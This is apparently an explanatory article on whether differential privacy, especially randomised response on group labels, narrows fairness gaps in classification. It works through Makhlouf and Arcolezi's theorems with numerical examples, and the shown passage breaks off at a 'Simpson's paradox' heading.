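# Differential privacy and fairness: does privacy protection benefit disadvantaged groups in classification?

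## What do privacy and fairness mean in this debate?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits what anyone can learn about one person from a dataset, a published statistic or a trained model. Organisations meet the standard by adding measured amounts of random noise. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have adopted it, as Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues report in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025). Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether automated decisions treat social groups alike. Both subjects are relevant to classification, where a program learns from past records to sort people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Noise that protects the people in those records also changes what the program learns, and the change may differ between groups.

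Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about who benefits from differential privacy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained neural networks with DP-SGD, a method that adds noise during training, and found that accuracy fell most for groups with few examples in the data. Their gender classifier, trained mostly on lighter-skinned faces, lost more accuracy on darker-skinned ones. Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, instead randomised several sensitive attributes before training and saw slightly fairer results. Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, then derived conditions under which randomising only the group label narrows the gap between groups in favourable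 decisions.

The findings conflict less than the titles do. The papers study different kinds of noise, which protect different information, and they mostly measure different gaps between groups.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The definition goes back to a 2006 conference paper, which Dwork, McSherry and colleagues later updated as *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and a randomised procedure M that turns a dataset into an output. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

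Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. Suppose a lender releases a noisy count of defaults, and without Maria's record the count has a 20% chance of coming out above 50. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding Maria's record can raise that chance to no more than 33%. Because the inequality holds in both directions, her record can lower the chance to no less than 12%. At ε = 5, the chance could rise as high as 99.5%. A real procedure may stay far below that limit, but the guarantee alone rules out little. According to Karmitsa and colleagues, analysts typically keep ε below 1 for simple statistics and often let it rise to 10 in deep learning.

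Many training methods satisfy only a looser version, which adds a small term δ (delta) to the right-hand side:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

δ is roughly the probability that the protection fails outright. It has to be tiny. A procedure that picks one person out of n at random and publishes that person's whole record would pass the test with δ just above 1/n, so δ must sit far below 1/n. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used δ = 0.000001 on datasets of around 60,000 examples. In the worst case that means an expected 0.06 exposed records.

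Differential privacy limits how much one person's participation can affect the results of an analysis, but not what others conclude from those results. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a medical study that shows smoking causes cancer, which may lead an insurer to raise a smoker's premium. The insurer would have done so whether or not the smoker took part, so Dwork and Roth argue that the study leaked nothing about him. Similarly, if loan records show that applicants from one district default more often, a differentially private model can still learn this pattern, and a lender can still refuse people because of it. The bound also loosens as more people share a fact, from ε for one person to kε for k people. The definition of differential privacy doesn't determine whether a model is fair.

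### Where the noise goes

An organisation can add noise at collection, at publication or during training. Under local differential privacy, each person's device or survey form randomises the answer before anyone else receives it. Under central differential privacy, a trusted party holds the true data and adds noise to the statistics it publishes or the models it trains. DP-SGD is normally central. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the practical reason for choosing the local kind: a hacker who breaks into the server gets only noisy records instead of the true data.

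The standard local method is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions. In the coin version, each respondent flips a fair coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is "yes" report "yes" 75% of the time, and everyone else does so 25% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1.

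To hit any chosen ε with a yes-or-no attribute, the method reports the true value with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

and the opposite value otherwise. At ε = 1 that is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 73% truthful answers. Imagine 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom belong to some group. About 219 of the 300 report their membership correctly, and about 188 of the 700 others report it falsely. An analyst who knows p can correct the total of roughly 408 back to 300, by subtracting the expected false reports, (1 − p) × 1,000, and dividing by 2p − 1. But the analyst cannot tell which 219 reports are true, and a classifier trained directly on the reported labels gets no correction at all. Its "group" is a blend, barely more than half of it genuine.

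For k categories, the truthful share is e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), which falls as k grows. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system that randomises self-reported race and ethnicity in six categories. At ε = 1, only 35% of such answers would be true under this formula.

Privacy noise causes larger errors when each person adds their own than when a central curator adds it once to the total. Dwork and colleagues compare these two ways to count how many of n people have some trait. The error of randomised response, in which each person randomises their own answer, grows with the square root of n, while the curator can add one draw of noise whose size does not depend on n. With 10,000 people and ε = 1, the typical error is about 96 people for randomised response and 1.4 for the curator. Even the curator's noise affects groups unequally, because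 an error of a given size distorts a count of 100 far more than a count of 10,000. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, treats this as the basic reason why privacy and fairness conflict.

The same ε can therefore mean very different amounts of disturbance.

| ε | e^ε | Truthful answers under randomised response (two categories) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
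| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, ran most of their DP-SGD experiments at ε = 5 and found clear losses of performance. Randomised response at ε = 5, by contrast, leaves fewer than 1% of group labels wrong. A reader therefore learns very little from comparing a DP-SGD study with a randomised-response study at the same ε.

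The methods also differ in what the noise protects. Makhlouf and Arcolezi randomise the group label and leave the rest of the training record, including the outcome, unchanged. Their guarantee therefore covers only the label, whereas DP-SGD's covers the whole training example. The label guarantee still holds after training, because no computation on a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the true labels again. However, a proxy, meaning a feature such as a postcode that carries information about group membership, may still reveal a label that randomised response has hidden.

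### Five ways to measure a gap

A hypothetical lender has 300 applicants from two districts, North and South. Approval is the favourable prediction. The lender's model uses features besides income, which is why people in the same income band get different decisions.

| District | Income | Applicants | Would repay | Approved | Approved and would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | High | 60 | 45 | 48 | 40 |
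| North | Low | 40 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| South | High | 80 | 60 | 56 | 50 |
| South | Low | 120 | 40 | 24 | 20 |

The fairness measures in this literature all come out of counts like these.

| Measure | What it compares | North | South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical disparity | Share approved | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Conditional statistical disparity | Share approved, high income | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
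| | Share approved, low income | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Equal opportunity difference | Share approved among those who would repay | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Equalized odds | The row above, and share approved among those who would not repay | 80% and 30% | 70% and 10% | 10 and 20 points |
| Accuracy gap | Share of correct predictions | 76% | 80% | 4 points, against North |

Statistical disparity can be calculated without knowing who would really repay. Conditional statistical disparity holds other features fixed. Here, half of the 20-point gap comes from South having more low-income applicants, and the other half remains between people with equal incomes. Strictly, the measure holds every other feature fixed, but in their experiments Makhlouf and Arcolezi fix only one, such as education or the number of prior offences.

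Equal opportunity applies only to people who deserve the favourable prediction, so it depends on the recorded outcome being right. Makhlouf and Arcolezi point out that the record may only contain past decisions, which may have been unfair. Equalized odds requires both error rates to match. Demelius and colleagues report the larger of the two differences, which would be 20 points for this lender. The accuracy gap weights wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally, and does not measure who gets the loans.

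So the same model disadvantages South by one measure and North by another. This explains much of the apparent contradiction in the research. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used accuracy and noted that equal opportunity does not apply to their tasks. For example, when a program guesses someone's gender from a photograph, neither answer is a benefit. Makhlouf and Arcolezi studied favourable decisions and left accuracy gaps for future work, though the 2023 paper by Arcolezi and colleagues did measure them.

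*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) compares how much accuracy each group loses when privacy is added, which differs from the accuracy gap that remains afterwards. Suppose adding privacy lowers accuracy from 76% to 75% for North and from 80% to 76% for South. South loses four times as much accuracy as North, but the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 1.

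### Unprivileged, few in number, or hard to predict

An unprivileged group receives the favourable prediction less often (or, in studies of accuracy, gets correct predictions less often). A minority group has fewer people in the data. A group is hard to predict when its members' outcomes follow a pattern that is hard for the model to learn. These properties don't always occur together, though people tend to assume they do. In the invented example, South is unprivileged on approvals but twice as large as North, which is the minority and is harder to predict.

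In real data also, the smaller group is not always the unprivileged one or the one a model classifies poorly. Black defendants make up about 60% of the Compas data that Makhlouf and Arcolezi use, but they are the unprivileged group because they receive the favourable prediction less often. In the LSAC data on law graduates, black candidates are unprivileged and only 6% of the total. Reptiles were a relatively small class in the animal photographs that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used for training, yet both the private and the ordinary model recognised them well. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) also reports that DP-SGD does not always reduce accuracy more for the minority group.

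The literature does not always distinguish "underrepresented" groups from "unprivileged" ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote about "underrepresented" groups, including the handwritten digit 8 after they had removed most of its examples. Arcolezi and colleagues call these groups "unprivileged" when they summarise that work. A reader who relies on the summary will see a contradiction that may not exist.

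### Which way a gap closes

A gap can shrink because the disadvantaged group does better or because the other group does worse. The lender could halve its statistical disparity by approving 20 more applicants from South. It could also halve the disparity by refusing 10 more from North, but nobody in South would benefit.

Makhlouf and Arcolezi found both patterns after randomising group labels. On the Adult income data, women's rate of favourable predictions rose from 0.91 to 0.93 while men's did not change. On Compas, statistical disparity fell from 0.21 to 0.15 because non-black defendants got fewer low-risk predictions, while black defendants were no more likely to get one than before. Gaps in accuracy can also narrow because accuracy falls. Demelius and colleagues describe earlier work in which very strong privacy made a model fairer by making it more random, which lowered its overall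 accuracy.

### The datasets that recur

- Adult holds records of 32,561 people, and the task is to predict whether someone's income is high or low. Studies usually compare men with women.
- Compas covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Journalists at ProPublica gathered it to examine a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending.
- LSAC comes from a Law School Admissions Council study, and the task is to predict who passes the bar exam.
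- German credit describes 1,000 loan applicants, and the task is to predict who will default.
- CelebA is a large collection of face photographs. Demelius and colleagues use it to classify gender and compare people who wear glasses with people who do not.

Researchers can use the same dataset to study different questions. Makhlouf and Arcolezi split the Compas dataset by race and predict the Compas tool's risk score, while Demelius and colleagues split the data by sex and predict re-arrest.

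## Why can hiding group membership in training data help the unprivileged group?

A classifier with access to group membership can treat two people differently even when their records are otherwise identical. It learns to do this when, among similar people in the training data, one group mostly had favourable outcomes and the other mostly unfavourable ones. Randomised response weakens that contrast by recording some people under the wrong group. With enough noise, the classifier makes the same prediction for similar people in both groups.

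Makhlouf, Arcolezi, Tamara Stefanović and Catuscia Palamidessi derived how much noise this takes. They presented their theorems at the IEEE Computer Security Foundations Symposium in July 2024, and call them preliminary because they cover only one sensitive attribute and three fairness measures.

### The setting and its main assumption

Every training record contains a group label, features such as income and education, and a favourable or unfavourable outcome. Makhlouf and Arcolezi train one model on the true records and another on the same records with randomised group labels, using the same algorithm and settings. They test both on records with true labels because a deployed model will probably receive true data. The method therefore protects the people in the training set, but not the people the model later classifies.

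Testing on noisy labels would also hide part of the gap. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) shows that gaps between reported groups understate gaps between true groups. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants belong to a group that a lender approves 20 percentage points less often than everyone else, and the lender's model ignores the reported label. At ε = 1, about 54% of applicants who report membership are true members, compared with 14% of those who don't, so the measured gap would be only 8 points.

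A cell is a combination of feature values, such as high income and a university degree. The theorems assume that, for each group in each cell, the model predicts whichever outcome is more common in the training data. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, justifies this rule on the grounds that it makes the fewest errors. Real learning algorithms only approximate the rule, partly because most cells contain few people or none when a dataset has many features.

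### How mixing changes a prediction

For a given cell and group a, Δ_a is the share of all training records that fall in the cell, belong to the group and have a favourable outcome, minus the corresponding share with an unfavourable outcome. The model predicts the favourable outcome for group a in that cell when Δ_a is zero or more.

Randomised response keeps each label with probability p and swaps it with probability 1 − p, whatever the person's features and outcome. On average, the records that carry label a afterwards are a fraction p of group a's records plus a fraction 1 − p of the other group's. This is true of the favourable records and of the unfavourable ones, so subtracting the second from the first gives the mixing lemma:

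Δ′_a = p·Δ_a + (1 − p)·Δ_other

Δ′_a is the same difference as Δ_a, calculated from the randomised labels. Mozannar and colleagues also use this relation, for any number of groups, but they invert it to recover the true frequencies from the noisy ones, so that a developer can train a model to meet a chosen fairness rule. In Makhlouf and Arcolezi's setting, nobody undoes the mixing, and it narrows the gap by itself.

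If Δ_a and Δ_other have the same sign, their mixture has that sign too and no prediction changes. Predictions can change only in cells where the two groups have different majority outcomes. Suppose Δ_a is negative and Δ_other is positive. Group a switches to the favourable prediction when (1 − p)·Δ_other is at least as large as p·|Δ_a|. Under randomised response p / (1 − p) equals e^ε, so the condition becomes

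e^ε ≤ Δ_other / |Δ_a|.

Makhlouf, Stefanović and colleagues (2023) also describe the opposite case in *On the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, where Δ_a is positive and Δ_other is negative. Group a then loses its favourable prediction when e^ε < |Δ_other| / Δ_a.

Since e^ε is greater than 1 for any positive ε, only the group whose Δ has the smaller absolute value can flip, and it then takes on the other group's prediction. The amount of noise needed depends on the ratio of the two absolute values. If the Δ values are +0.30 and −0.01, the second group flips at ε = 3.4, when 97% of labels are still true. If they are +0.30 and −0.29, it flips only at ε = 0.03, when the labels are close to random.

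### Why the conditional gap can only shrink

Conditional statistical disparity compares the two groups within a cell. Everyone in the same group and cell gets the same prediction, so the disparity is +1 if only the privileged group gets the favourable prediction, −1 if only the unprivileged group does, and 0 if the predictions match. Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove that randomising the labels always either leaves the disparity unchanged or reduces it to zero.

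1. If the disparity starts at 0, both groups have the same majority outcome. Mixing preserves it, so the disparity stays at 0.
2. If the disparity starts at +1, the groups have opposite majorities. When neither group flips, the disparity stays at +1. When exactly one flips, the predictions match and the disparity becomes 0.
3. To reach −1, both groups would have to flip. The unprivileged group flips only if e^ε is at most Δ_privileged / |Δ_unprivileged|, and the privileged group flips only if e^ε is below the same fraction turned upside down. One of those two fractions must be 1 or less, while e^ε is greater than 1, so both groups cannot flip.
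4. If the disparity starts at −1, the same argument applies with the groups exchanged.

The proof leaves open which group flips, so the gap may close without anyone in the unprivileged group gaining.

### A worked example

Makhlouf and Arcolezi built several small artificial datasets to test the theorems. In one, called S2, each person has a single feature, x, which is 0 or 1.

| Group | x = 0 | x = 1 |
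|---|---|---|
| Privileged (66% of people) | 28%, all favourable | 38%, all favourable |
| Unprivileged (34% of people) | 22%, all unfavourable | 12%, all favourable |

A model trained on the true labels predicts every outcome correctly. It gives the favourable prediction to everyone in the privileged group and to 12 of every 34 people (35%) in the unprivileged group, so the statistical disparity is about 0.65.

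At x = 1, most people in both groups have favourable outcomes, so noise in the group labels changes nothing. At x = 0, Δ is +0.28 for the privileged group and −0.22 for the unprivileged group. Because the unprivileged group's Δ is smaller in magnitude, enough noise flips it to positive. This happens once e^ε falls to 0.28 / 0.22, or 1.27, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.24. At that level, only 56% of group labels are true.

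| ε | True labels | Δ′ privileged, x = 0 | Δ′ unprivileged, x = 0 | Statistical disparity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | +0.280 | −0.220 | 0.65 | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | +0.146 | −0.086 | 0.65 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | +0.091 | −0.031 | 0.65 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 57% | +0.067 | −0.007 | 0.65 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 55% | +0.055 | +0.005 | 0 | 78% |
| 0 | 50% | +0.030 | +0.030 | 0 | 78% |

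Fairness and accuracy stay the same until the threshold, then change at once. Below it, the model gives everyone the favourable prediction, which is wrong for the 22% of people whose outcomes were unfavourable. Makhlouf and Arcolezi also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on their artificial datasets. Accuracy fell most on S2, by about 20 percentage points.

Everyone who gains in this example has an unfavourable recorded outcome. The equal opportunity difference was already zero, because the original model gave the favourable prediction to every unprivileged person with a favourable outcome. The change is an improvement if the records contain a biased manager's past hiring decisions, because the new model stops repeating the bias. But if they contain actual loan repayments, the lender now approves people who will default.

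The weight given to each kind of mistake also matters. The majority rule treats a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal as equally bad, and *Classification* notes that weighting them differently would move the threshold away from one half. Suppose a cautious lender approves a group in a cell only if at least 80% of its members repaid. The mixing lemma still works if the favourable share is multiplied by 0.2 and the unfavourable share by 0.8. At x = 0, S2 then has values of +0.056 and −0.176, so the decision for the privileged group flips. Once ε drops below about 1.1, the lender refuses everyone with x = 0. Statistical disparity falls from 0.65 to 0.22, but nobody in the unprivileged group gains.

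### From cells to whole groups

Statistical disparity compares whole groups, so it also depends on how each group's members are spread across the cells. If the features are independent of group membership, both groups are spread across the cells in the same way. Statistical disparity is then the average of the conditional disparities, weighted by each cell's share of the population.

For that average to shrink, the cells must not favour different groups. Suppose 60% of people are in cells where only the privileged group gets the favourable prediction, and 40% are in cells where only the unprivileged group does. The overall disparity is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If noise closes the gap only in the second set of cells, the disparity rises to 0.6. Makhlouf and Arcolezi rule this out by assuming "uniform discrimination", meaning that if one group has a lower rate of favourable outcomes in some cell, it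 doesn't have a higher rate in any other. They argue that a parole system biased against an ethnic group for minor crimes is unlikely to be biased in its favour for major ones.

Under these two conditions, statistical disparity also ends up between its original value and zero. The dataset S1 satisfies both. Half of each group has x = 0, where Δ is +0.35 for the privileged group and −0.15 for the unprivileged group, so the theoretical threshold is ln(0.35 / 0.15), or about 0.85. The disparity in the random forests' predictions, averaged over 100 runs, began to fall at ε = 0.85 and reached zero as the noise increased.

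S2 does not meet the independence condition, because 65% of the unprivileged group has x = 0 compared with 42% of the privileged group. For such data, Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove the weaker result that the disparity can move only in favour of the group that is worse off within cells, because every flip either gives that group favourable predictions or takes them from the other group. In S2 the disparity ends at exactly zero, but in other datasets it can reverse.

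Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, extend part of the analysis to any number of groups. They prove that randomised response never widens the largest gap between groups' rates of favourable recorded outcomes in the training data. But a smaller gap in the data does not necessarily change a model's predictions. In S2, the gap between the reported groups falls from 0.65 to 0.27 at ε = 1, while the majority-rule model's predictions stay the same.

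Ghoukasian and Asoodeh therefore add a theorem that connects the two gaps when there are two groups. It compares equally accurate classifiers that make favourable predictions as often as favourable outcomes occur and could not become fairer without losing accuracy. The theorem also requires each group's share of the data to stay the same, but randomised response changes the apparent shares whenever the groups differ in size. At ε = 1, for example, it reduces the privileged group's apparent share of S2 from 66% to 57%.

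### Equal opportunity

Makhlouf and Arcolezi prove that the equal opportunity difference also ends up between its old value and zero if the recorded outcome is reliable. They call the outcome reliable when both groups have the same rate of favourable outcomes within each cell.

Taken literally, the definition makes the theorem trivial. Groups with equal rates have the same majority outcome in every cell, so randomising group labels can't change a prediction. The proof instead relies on people with favourable outcomes having the same distribution of features in both groups. The paper's example dataset, S7, meets this condition but doesn't fit the definition. In its first cell, all of the privileged group has favourable outcomes but only 36% of the unprivileged group does.

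Under the second condition the theorem has real content. S7 has five cells, and the groups' majorities differ in two of them. In one, Δ is +0.05 for the privileged group and −0.07 for the unprivileged group, so the privileged group flips when ε falls below 0.34. In the other, the values are +0.05 and −0.04, and the unprivileged group flips at 0.22. The majority rule then gives these rates of favourable predictions among people with favourable outcomes:

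| ε | Privileged | Unprivileged | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.34 | 85% | 48% | 37 points |
| Between 0.22 and 0.34 | 67% | 48% | 19 points |
| Below 0.22 | 67% | 67% | 0 |

Only the second half of the improvement helps the unprivileged group, because the first half comes entirely from deserving members of the privileged group losing favourable predictions.

The condition is hard to meet. In a loan dataset, people who repay would need to have the same mix of incomes in both groups, which is unlikely if one group is poorer overall.

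Makhlouf and Arcolezi state that "none of our results depend" on which of the two groups is larger. The proofs support this for the direction in which each gap moves. However, Δ is a share of all records, so a group's size can still affect whose predictions flip.

### Why maximum noise is the same as deleting the label

At ε = 0, p is one half, so each reported group label is equally likely to be right or wrong. By the mixing lemma, both groups then have the same Δ, which is half the sum of their original Δs. The model therefore predicts the majority outcome among everyone in the cell, regardless of group. As Makhlouf and Arcolezi note, a model trained without any group label would do the same.

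Well before ε reaches 0, a model can make the same predictions as it would with the group label deleted. In S2, this happens at every ε below 0.24. Deleting the label brings the conditional disparity to zero in every cell, so randomising it can match that result but not improve on it.

Randomising group labels has an advantage over removing them because it keeps some information about groups. Mozannar and colleagues point out that credit card companies may not ask applicants about race, yet must prove that their decisions don't discriminate. A company could use noisy labels, corrected for the known error rate, to measure gaps between groups without knowing any person's group for certain. With no labels, it would have to guess group membership from proxies. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh likewise find that a completely random label minimises the gap in the training data, but they exclude it because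 it has no other use. If the law already bars a lender's model from using the group label, randomising that label can't make the model's predictions fairer.

Deleting group labels often fails to make a classifier fair, because proxies remain in the data. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where visits to many sites each correlate slightly with gender and together can identify it fairly accurately. A classifier without the label can then learn an equivalent rule from those features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls removing protected attributes ineffective for the same reason.

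The mixing lemma explains why randomising has this limit too. Suppose a postcode contains members of only one group, a. The other group's Δ in that cell is zero, so Δ′_a is p·Δ_a. This has the same sign as Δ_a, so the prediction stays the same at every level of noise.

Less extreme differences between the groups' features can have the same effect. In another of Makhlouf and Arcolezi's artificial datasets, S4, both groups get identical predictions within each cell, but the unprivileged group has more members in the cell with unfavourable predictions. The statistical disparity stayed at 0.26 even at ε = 0.1.

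## Does that benefit depend on group size, and when does it reverse?

Randomising group labels never widens the gap within a cell, whichever group is larger. But group size affects whose outcomes change when the gap closes, so how much the unprivileged group benefits depends on which group is larger. The gap between whole groups is less predictable, and can reverse or even grow when the two groups differ in their other features.

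### Why group size affects who moves

When the two groups' majority outcomes in a cell differ, only the group whose Δ has the smaller absolute value can flip. Δ is measured as a share of the whole dataset, so doubling a group's share of the data doubles its Δ values if the group's makeup stays the same. The smaller group is therefore more likely to flip.

With enough noise, the model predicts whichever outcome is more common in the whole cell, so the sum of the two Δ values shows which outcome it will predict. As the unprivileged group grows, its unfavourable records lower the sum, so the group becomes less likely to benefit.

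In the artificial dataset S2, the two groups have opposite outcomes at x = 0. Applying the mixing lemma to versions of S2 that differ only in the sizes of the groups gives these results:

| Unprivileged share of data | Δ privileged, x = 0 | Δ unprivileged, x = 0 | Who moves | Below ε = | Disparity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.382 | −0.065 | Unprivileged group gains | 1.78 | 0.65 → 0 |
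| 34% (original) | +0.280 | −0.220 | Unprivileged group gains | 0.24 | 0.65 → 0 |
| 50% | +0.212 | −0.324 | Privileged group loses | 0.42 | 0.65 → 0.22 |
| 66% | +0.144 | −0.427 | Privileged group loses | 1.09 | 0.65 → 0.22 |
| 90% | +0.042 | −0.582 | Privileged group loses | 2.62 | 0.65 → 0.22 |

The unprivileged group gains in the original S2 because it is small. The effect reverses when this group reaches about 40% of the data. When it makes up 66%, the privileged group's rate of favourable predictions drops from 100% to 58%, while the unprivileged group's rate stays at 35%. Accuracy falls by 14 percentage points, and every new error is an unfavourable prediction for someone whose actual outcome was favourable.

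Philosophers call this kind of change "levelling down". *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains the objection that someone who cares only about equality would rather make everyone equally badly off than let some people be better off than others. Here the two groups still don't end up equal. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a different measure, how easily a classifier can tell the two outcomes apart. In some data, noise narrows the gap on that measure because the privileged group loses its advantage faster.

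### Checking the published examples

Makhlouf and Arcolezi report that the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions tends to rise in all their synthetic datasets. The mixing lemma confirms this for S1, S2, S3 and S5, the four datasets whose group rates they plot. But in S4, neither group's predictions change.

The printed formula for S1's threshold inverts the ratio of the two Δ values. It gives −0.85, and the inequality behind it describes a loss for the privileged group. With the ratio corrected, the threshold is the reported 0.85, and the unprivileged group gains below it.

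However, the choice of datasets favours this result. The unprivileged group is never the majority in the six datasets of the main experiments. It makes up 30% of S1, 34% of S2, 38% of S6 and half of S3, S4 and S5. If the groups in S1 swapped sizes, the threshold would still be 0.85 and a graph of the disparity would look the same, falling from 0.5 to 0. But the model would end up approving half of each group, whereas in the original S1 it ends up approving everyone.

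Noise can also change both groups' rates in the same dataset. In S6, which has five cells, the majority rule predicts that enough noise raises the unprivileged group's rate from 32% to 79% and lowers the privileged group's from 100% to 85%. The privileged group loses in the one cell where most people overall have unfavourable outcomes.

Compas is the only one of the four real datasets with an unprivileged majority, and the only one where the gap narrowed because the privileged group received fewer favourable predictions. But group size may not be the reason, since only 24% of outcomes in Compas are favourable, compared with at least 71% in the others. Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, found that the share of favourable outcomes affects which group's rate of favourable predictions changes. This fits the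 lemma, because both group size and the share of favourable outcomes affect the sum of the Δs.

### Noise designed around group size

Ordinary randomised response treats both groups' labels alike. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh looked for the label noise that most reduces the gap in recorded outcomes at a given ε. They found that with two groups, the best method completely randomises the larger group's labels and keeps each of the smaller group's labels with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is about 82% at ε = 1. The larger group's labels are randomised whether or not that group is the unprivileged one.

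In the original S2 at ε = 1, this method would reduce the gap in recorded outcomes between the reported groups from 0.65 to 0.19, while ordinary randomised response would reduce it to 0.27. A majority-rule model would give the unprivileged group more favourable predictions once ε fell below about 0.32, so this would happen at a slightly weaker level of privacy than before.

The method has a very different effect when the unprivileged group is 66% of S2. Half of that group's records now carry the privileged label, whatever the value of ε. Out of every 100 people, about 21 of these mislabelled records fall at x = 0, all with unfavourable outcomes, compared with only 14 records from the privileged group itself. The model therefore predicts an unfavourable outcome for the privileged group at x = 0, even when ε is so large that the formal privacy guarantee offers little protection.

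### How the gap can reverse

Proxies can spread the two groups differently across the cells. When the unprivileged group gains the favourable prediction in a cell, the disparity falls by the share of that group's members who are in the cell. This share can exceed the original disparity.

For this reason, Makhlouf and Arcolezi's theorem for such data fixes only the direction of the change, and nothing stops the disparity at zero. They built S5 to show how far it can go. Out of every 100 people, S5 contains:

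| Group | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged (50 people) | 3 favourable, 24 unfavourable | 17 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 3 favourable |
| Unprivileged (50 people) | 3 unfavourable | 17 favourable, 27 unfavourable | 3 favourable |

A majority-rule model trained on the true labels approves the privileged group at x = 1 and x = 2, but the unprivileged group only at x = 2. It therefore approves 46% of the privileged group and 6% of the unprivileged group, a disparity of +0.40. At x = 1, the Δ values are +0.14 and −0.10, so the model also approves the unprivileged group there once ε falls below ln(0.14 / 0.10), or 0.34. It then approves 94% of that group, and the disparity becomes −0.48, which is larger than the original gap and puts the privileged group at a disadvantage. In Makhlouf and Arcolezi's experiment with random forests, the disparity similarly went from about +0.39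 to −0.46.

S3 is the same as S5 except that seven of the unprivileged people at x = 1 move to x = 0. The unprivileged group switches at a much higher ε, 1.54, and the disparity goes from +0.40 to −0.34 under the majority rule. The disparity reverses in both datasets because the share of the unprivileged group at x = 1 (74% in S3 and 88% in S5) exceeds the original 40-point disparity. It grows in size only in S5, where that share is more than twice the original disparity.

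In S5, the noisy model gives both groups the same prediction in every cell, so the reversal doesn't mean that the model has started to discriminate between similar people. The remaining gap exists because 54% of the privileged group has x = 0, compared with 6% of the unprivileged group. A model trained without group labels would produce the same gap. The change is an improvement for someone who wants people with equal features to be treated equally, but a failure for someone who wants equal approval rates.

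Nobody in the privileged group loses an approval in S5, because the model approves 70 people out of 100 instead of 26. Many institutions can't increase approvals that much. Suppose a college has 26 places and ranks applicants by their predicted chance of success. With true labels, it admits 23 privileged and 3 unprivileged applicants. With completely random labels, it admits the six people at x = 2 and has to fill the other 20 places by lottery from the 64 people at x = 1. On average, the privileged group then gets about 9 places and the unprivileged group about 17.

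### When different cells favour different groups

Even the direction of the theorem's result depends on the uniform discrimination assumption, which rules out some cells favouring one group while others favour another. Without it, an overall disparity against women could rise and then fall as privacy became stronger, because noise might close the gap in cells that favoured women before it closed the gap in cells that favoured men.

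Makhlouf and Arcolezi defend the assumption with the example of loans. They consider it unlikely that a lender who accepts one group more often at one loan amount would accept the other group more often at a different amount. But the assumption fails in their own German credit data when they divide applicants by credit history. The table gives the share of favourable outcomes minus the share of unfavourable ones.

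| Credit history | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments or defaults | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Repaid on time | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Women have better outcomes than men in the first row and worse outcomes in the second. Makhlouf and Arcolezi say this is why, as they added noise, the fairness measures showed no stable trend on the German credit dataset.

The mixing lemma casts doubt on that explanation. All four numbers are positive, so a majority-rule model that used only credit history and gender would approve everyone at every level of noise, and the instability must involve something else. Makhlouf and Arcolezi themselves suggest that credit history may be the wrong feature, or may not be the main influence on the decision. The dataset is also small, with 200 people in each test set. About 62 of them are women, so a change in one woman's prediction moves the women's rate by 1.6 percentage points.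 Makhlouf and Arcolezi average over 100 runs, which smooths out some of this variation, but every run draws on the same 1,000 people.

The data may also contain mistakes. About 82% of applicants with late payments or defaults have favourable outcomes, compared with 65% of those who repaid on time, the opposite of what a lender would expect. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, in *South German Credit* (2019), warns that the widely used version of the German data has "severe errors in the coding information" and offers a corrected version. It also says the sample deliberately includes far more bad credits than normal. The Δ values therefore partly reflect this sampling, and a lender's full records could give different thresholds.

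### Simpson's paradox

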